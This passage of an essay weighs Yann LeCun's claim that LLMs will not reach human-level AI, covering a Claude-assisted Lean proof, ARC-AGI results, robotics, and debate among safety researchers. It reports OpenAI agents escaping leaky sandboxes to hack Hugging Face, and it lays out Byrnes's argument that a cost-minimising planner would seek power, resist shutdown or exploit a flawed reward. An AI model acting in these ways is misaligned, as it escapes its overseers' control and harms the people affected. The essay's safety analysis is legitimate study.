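In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he chose the direction, had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to try them on the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is a sum over the whole numbers up to X, for which Claude proposed chaining together √X theta lifts, which carry functions with one kind of symmetry over to functions with another. Alpöge expected that line alone to astonish mathematicians.

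Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it shows less than people think. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) makes two main points. The first is that current AI could not have produced the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The second is that the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years, and that fields like medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

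His first point is right about this proof but doesn't hold for AI mathematics in general. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The chess comparison also seems off, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people use every day for other work.

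Marcus's point about checking is stronger. Lean doesn't find proofs, but it shows a model at once, and with near certainty, whether a step works. In his complaint about elegance, Marcus repeats Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the written version. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, which is still far too long for anyone to have digested, so it's too early to say, as Marcus does, that the proof has taught mathematicians no new techniques.

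Of LeCun's arguments, the proof most weakens the one that errors accumulate until a long answer is bound to fail. At ten tokens a line, his formula would require fewer than one bad token in about 250 million for an even chance of a correct proof. Nobody thinks Claude is that accurate. It could write a correct proof of this length because it could find and repair its mistakes, which the proof checker Lean flagged. The proof does not refute the reading of LeCun's claim on which LLMs alone are insufficient for human-level AI, since Claude had help from both Lean and a mathematician.

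### Puzzles designed to defeat memory

In 2024, Chollet accepted that a score of 80% on ARC, without training aimed at the test, would be a sign that LLMs might be on track for AGI. The best LLM approach had reached about 35% at the time. It used a small model that its developers had trained on millions of generated puzzles and then, for each test puzzle, briefly trained again on that puzzle's examples. Chollet told Patel that such systems scored 1 or 2% without this last step.

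Chollet and others have since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured-grid format, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
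| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | none | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The earlier scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The later scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

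LLMs have scored above Chollet's bar, and on harder tests than the one he was discussing. His proviso is difficult for outsiders to check, because companies don't publish everything they train on and have good reason to practise on puzzles similar to those in a famous benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this suspicion than a set of static grids, because a player has to explore each environment to learn how it works. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from a more favourable setup, which shows that these scores measure the model together with the software around it. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months is hard to explain if LLMs only retrieve what they have memorised.

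### Robots and office work

LeCun expects LLMs to fail at dealing with the physical world, and the record here is mixed. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A simulation leaves out much of the difficulty of handling real objects, and a 39% failure rate would be intolerable in a kitchen. But if text prediction taught a model nothing usable about bodies and objects, the score should have been close to zero.

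Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a real humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, on a job that suits robots because the parts and movements repeat. Google built this family of models on its Gemini LLM and trained them further on robot data, so the result is better evidence that an LLM can be a useful part of a robot's control system than that text alone is enough.

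LeCun remains unimpressed. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that no robot can yet match what a ten-year-old can do without training (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He also said that no self-driving car can drive everywhere in all conditions. He is right about the gap, but it counts against every existing approach. Robots that run on JEPA, LeCun's own design, can pick up objects and put them down, but they can't clear a dinner table either.

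LeCun's own company may not want to do without language models. Two days after he spoke, the AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido told another audience in Seoul that factory robots should combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, according to 김 (2026), *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and quickly produces movements. Developers usually build one from a language model that has learned to handle images. In Garrido's proposal, the world model would predict the results of those movements. This fits better with reading LeCun's claim as saying that language models are insufficient than as saying that they are the wrong road.

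The most awkward result for scaling proponents comes from ordinary office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but overall the models did much worse than their results in mathematics would suggest.

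### Where LeCun now draws the line

In Seoul, LeCun attributed this unevenness to data, saying that LLMs excel where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, but struggle with the real world, where most information is far less predictable than language. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his observation that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots struggle with household tasks. He had said much the same in Paris in July, when he granted that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), also covering the Seoul event, reports his harshest version of the claim, that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated.

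LeCun has changed his position on mathematics. His Harvard slides of March 2024 listed it among the things LLMs are not good for, but by October 2026 it was one of two exceptions he made. His 2023 reason for making an exception of code was principled and also covers mathematics. But he applied it to mathematics only after the models had succeeded there, so he deserves less credit than he would for a prediction.

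Marcus has a different explanation from LeCun's. He thinks mathematics and code stand out because a machine can check the answer, which lets developers train a model on its own successes and lets the model catch its own mistakes. Both explanations fit mathematics and programming, which use symbols and allow checking, but they predict different results on Epoch's tasks. A research memo consists entirely of symbols, so LeCun's explanation implies that an LLM should write it well. Marcus's implies that an LLM should struggle, because no program can tell a good memo from a mediocre one. Epoch's results fit Marcus's explanation better.

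The two explanations also lead to different expectations about robots. If progress depends on being able to check results, LLM-based robots should improve quickly at tasks where a sensor or simulator can detect whether they succeeded, even when the data is continuous and noisy. If LeCun is right, they should level off well short of a ten-year-old's abilities.

### What still counts as an LLM

Much of the argument depends on whether the systems behind these results are still LLMs. Besides training them to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. Many of the systems also take in images, and most can run programs and search for information. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort also combined many copies of a model. The successful group had roughly 10,000 copies working at once, according to the company's account as relayed in *Revisiting my master's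 thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026). They took 88 hours to find a proposed solution, which would have taken one copy about a century, and another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

Scaling proponents tend to see reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of answering as natural and fairly straightforward additions to a scaled-up model. When Patel put this to Chollet in 2024, Chollet disagreed: "It is everything. It is the important part." In Chollet's view, a system that learns or searches while it works falls outside the LLM paradigm, and its successes show that people who said scaling wouldn't be enough were right.

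Chollet has a point against anyone who claimed that training bigger networks to predict more text would be enough. Most of the gains since 2024 have depended on reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as size. If "LLM" means a network that has only learned to predict text, the insufficiency reading looks correct, but it matters little because no leading company is trying to reach human-level AI that way.

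LeCun can't easily use the narrow definition, though. He made his claim about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and his 2023 list took such feedback into account. He objected to the autoregressive architecture, which the systems that proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved ARC-AGI-3 still use, so they are LLMs by his own standard. Reinforcement learning changes what the network learns, and tools change what it can do with its output, but neither adds the separate world model and planner that he says it needs.

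LeCun also used this standard in a forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, when he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least not as the central component of an AI system. The forecast runs until January 2030, and almost two years in, LLMs are more central than they were when he made it. His own timetable has also become harder to reconcile with the forecast. On the schedule he gave at Brown in April 2026, the replacement for LLMs could still be a promising research programme in 2031, a year after the forecast's deadline.

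## How AI safety researchers answered

LeCun tends to claim both that LLMs will not reach human-level AI and that people have little to fear from AI. The Decoder reported that, while still at Meta, he called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". In 2023 he had discussed a proposed six-month pause in AI development with the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he is sceptical of "AI doomerism" and briefly explains why he thinks LLMs won't scale to AGI.

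AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI from causing serious harm, can accept what he says about LLMs and still reject the reassurance. LeCun's own 2024 slides say that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains", and add, "We should welcome that not fear it." The off-ramp claim is therefore about which route leads there and how long it takes. To get from it to the conclusion that there is little to fear, someone would need all of the following:

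- LLMs will not reach human-level AI;
- no other design will reach it soon;
- AI short of human level can't do very serious harm;
- by the time people can build human-level AI, they will know how to make it safe.

### How long the other road might be

In June 2023 LeCun compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said that nobody had invented turbojets yet and that they later became "incredibly reliable and safe" (Fortune, 2023). The date weakens his comparison, because Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January 1930, seven years before he got one running. LeCun's 2022 paper is at a similar stage, since it describes a design that other people can examine for faults before it is built.

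Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, examined LeCun's proposed design in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes doesn't predict how soon the design will work, but he argues that making it safe may take longer than making it capable. If researchers leave the machine's motives until last, they could discover, and perhaps publish, a recipe for powerful AI that is indifferent to people before anyone has a recipe for friendly AI. This applies whether the work takes five years or fifty. In April 2023, LeCun answered such worries by saying that without a "semi credible design" people were "discussing the sex of angels", although he had published a design himself less than a year earlier.

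LLMs might also help researchers reach human-level AI sooner by another route. LeCun makes an exception for code and mathematics, and much of AI research consists of writing code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, made a similar argument after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. After earlier results, one could still ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the same process might reach that level.

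People named the problem in advance, which is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking but doesn't show that they were right about what a proof would signal. It is easy to test whether a program runs faster, but not whether a line of research deserves a year's work, and models did poorly on Epoch's research tasks. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for the routine parts of AI research than for choosing what to try.

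In an interview published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) notes that he is the only one of the three "godfathers" of AI who isn't deeply concerned. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Yoshua Bengio warned in May 2026 that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their disagreement doesn't show who is right, but all three have won the Turing Award, so LeCun's award is no reason to dismiss the worry.

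The off-ramp claim is strongest as an objection to short timetables like Bengio's. If LLMs are nowhere near human level and nothing else is close, human-level AI is much less likely to arrive within ten years. The claim is a much weaker objection to Byrnes's argument, which is about the design LeCun wants to build instead.

### Leaky sandboxes

AI doesn't have to be near human level to do damage. Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about both LLMs and extinction, and rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that AI is already causing harm and that there are many real risks.

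In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. They were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments, but he said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

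LeCun may well be right about the cause, and better sandboxes would certainly help, but his explanation gives little reason to expect the labs to prevent the next accident. Forlini adds that an OpenAI safety researcher had just made the same complaint, listing weak security among the main ways AI could do serious damage. LeCun's other point, that the agents did as they were asked, isn't very comforting either, because safety researchers have long worried about systems that pursue their assigned task by means nobody wanted.

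### What the guardrails would have to get right

LeCun thinks human-level AI can be safe mainly because of his own architecture. In his slides, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning trains an LLM further on examples of good behaviour, and developers have to hope that it behaves well in situations the examples didn't cover. LeCun relies instead on the guardrail costs, which are part of the total that his planner minimises.

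These costs are fixed, so the machine can't change them by learning. They apply to every state the machine predicts while planning, and at every level of the plan. When the future is uncertain, the planner can prepare for the worst case instead of the average.

LeCun's proposed design has an advantage over an LLM because it has a definite place to put a safety rule. If the rule and the predictions are right and the penalty is high enough, the planner will reject any plan that breaks the rule. But this guarantee applies only to the cost the machine computes, which may not match what its designers intended.

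LeCun also made a shorter argument on Twitter. He wrote that engineers "only design machines that minimize costs" and that, since a cost can't go below zero, minimising it can't make a machine's behaviour diverge "unless you're really stupid". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*, replies that what matters is whether the problem is convex, not whether the machine maximises or minimises, and that the problems people want AGI to solve typically aren't convex. In a convex problem, any solution better than all its neighbours is also the best overall. A simpler objection is that a lower limit on the cost doesn't limit what the machine does to reduce it. A machine that minimises its chance of failure can always get a little closer to zero by acquiring more computers, more backup power and more control over anyone who might interfere.

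Byrnes applies this kind of reasoning to the 2022 paper. The machine it proposes has a cost module with two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is fixed and measures the machine's discomfort in each state of the world as a single number, similar to pain and hunger in an animal. The "critic" learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. The paper suggests several drives for the fixed part, including pain, hunger, curiosity, a liking for human company and praise, and a dislike of seeing people in pain.

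Some of these drives would work against human control. Suppose a robot's hunger measures its battery charge, and its world model predicts that people might decide not to recharge it. Plans that secure power without asking anyone will then have a lower cost. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes points out that even the goal of designing a better solar cell has this effect. He adds that a machine may not learn well without curiosity.

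The friendly drives are supposed to outweigh all this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" Engineers train a network to imitate the scores, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds on a permanent heroin drip. The frozen network could give this scene the highest scores, because the people are near the robot, feel joy, and keep thanking it.

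Byrnes doesn't say that the machine would necessarily do this, but he argues that avoiding it would require two learned parts to give sensible outputs far outside their training. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the machine has tried. Safety researchers call these problems outer and inner alignment. They are difficult because the planner searches for low scores. Suppose the cost module wrongly gives a low score to one harmful plan in a million. A test on a thousand harmful plans would almost certainly miss the error. But a planner that considers a hundred million such plans will find about a hundred with low scores, and if they also complete the task efficiently, it will choose one of them.

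In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract representations, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the frozen network's task easier. But people would then have to label representations they can't read. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its representations can change while the module that scores them has to stay fixed. With JEPA, a guardrail also can't penalise a harm that depends on a detail the encoder has dropped.

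Byrnes also sees some promise in penalising any plan that looks too unfamiliar, but the obvious versions would stop the machine from learning new things or doing research. He gives some weight to the fact that people have brains and are sometimes kind, though kindness might depend on growing up with a human body among other humans.

LeCun would probably reply that his paper is a sketch, and that engineers will work out the guardrails as they test real systems. He has written that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, will be "manageable & less difficult than many have claimed". Byrnes replies that the guardrails are different from the other missing details. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and postponed the question of whether it would care about people, Byrnes would want all other work to stop until that question was answered.

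I find Byrnes convincing on the main point, which is that an explicit place for safety rules is useful but doesn't supply the rules. -- 

He also concedes that LeCun's approach would let researchers make detailed interventions, because they know which part of the system holds the world model and which part judges the plans, even if the numbers inside each part are hard to interpret.

### Corporations and von Neumann

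LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun said people already know how to manage entities more capable than any individual, because they use corporate law to control companies. Yudkowsky answered that human groups scale very poorly. He said it wasn't clear that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension". If groups do scale that poorly, experience with companies is weak evidence that people could manage a machine that can outthink everyone in them.

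Yudkowsky's answer is right about only some kinds of work. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a huge online team at chess, even though grandmasters were advising it. But a thousand people can build far more cars than one genius. Another critic, Daniel Eth, challenged the analogy itself by pointing to the East India Company, which raised armies and took over a large part of the world under corporate law.

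LeCun also wrote that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over, whereas "we will obviously design them to not do so". Byrnes's hungry robot is a direct answer, since nobody designed it to seek power. LeCun added that, at worst, researchers wouldn't find a way to make such systems safe, and so "we won't deploy them". This assumes that developers will recognise the danger in time and hold back, even with competitors close behind. That assumption is hard to reconcile with his complaint in 2026 that the labs can't build a proper sandbox.

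### Do the warnings themselves do harm?

In the same exchange, LeCun accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers. He later told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. He also told Forlini that such talk by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman was "incredibly destructive for everybody". The Decoder found real distress in messages from an online group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. One person described "months of grief" and another had trouble sleeping and eating.

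Yudkowsky replied that LeCun, as a lead employee at Facebook, had contributed to "a *lot* of cases of teenage depression". That was a good retort, but as Yudkowsky more or less admitted, LeCun's conduct couldn't excuse his own. A better reply is that a frightening claim can be true. If the risk is substantial, people need to hear about it, and the distress is a reason to tell them carefully. If it's negligible, the warnings do harm for nothing. LeCun's charge therefore depends on his being right about the danger, so it can't be used as evidence that he is.

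Marcus's position is between the two. He thinks the constant focus on extinction has made matters worse, but he defends Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whose viral post said employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus doesn't share the belief, but he was glad the public had learned what people inside the companies think. LeCun attributes the belief to "paranoia" rather than salesmanship, and told Forlini that as marketing it was the worst campaign "you can possibly imagine".
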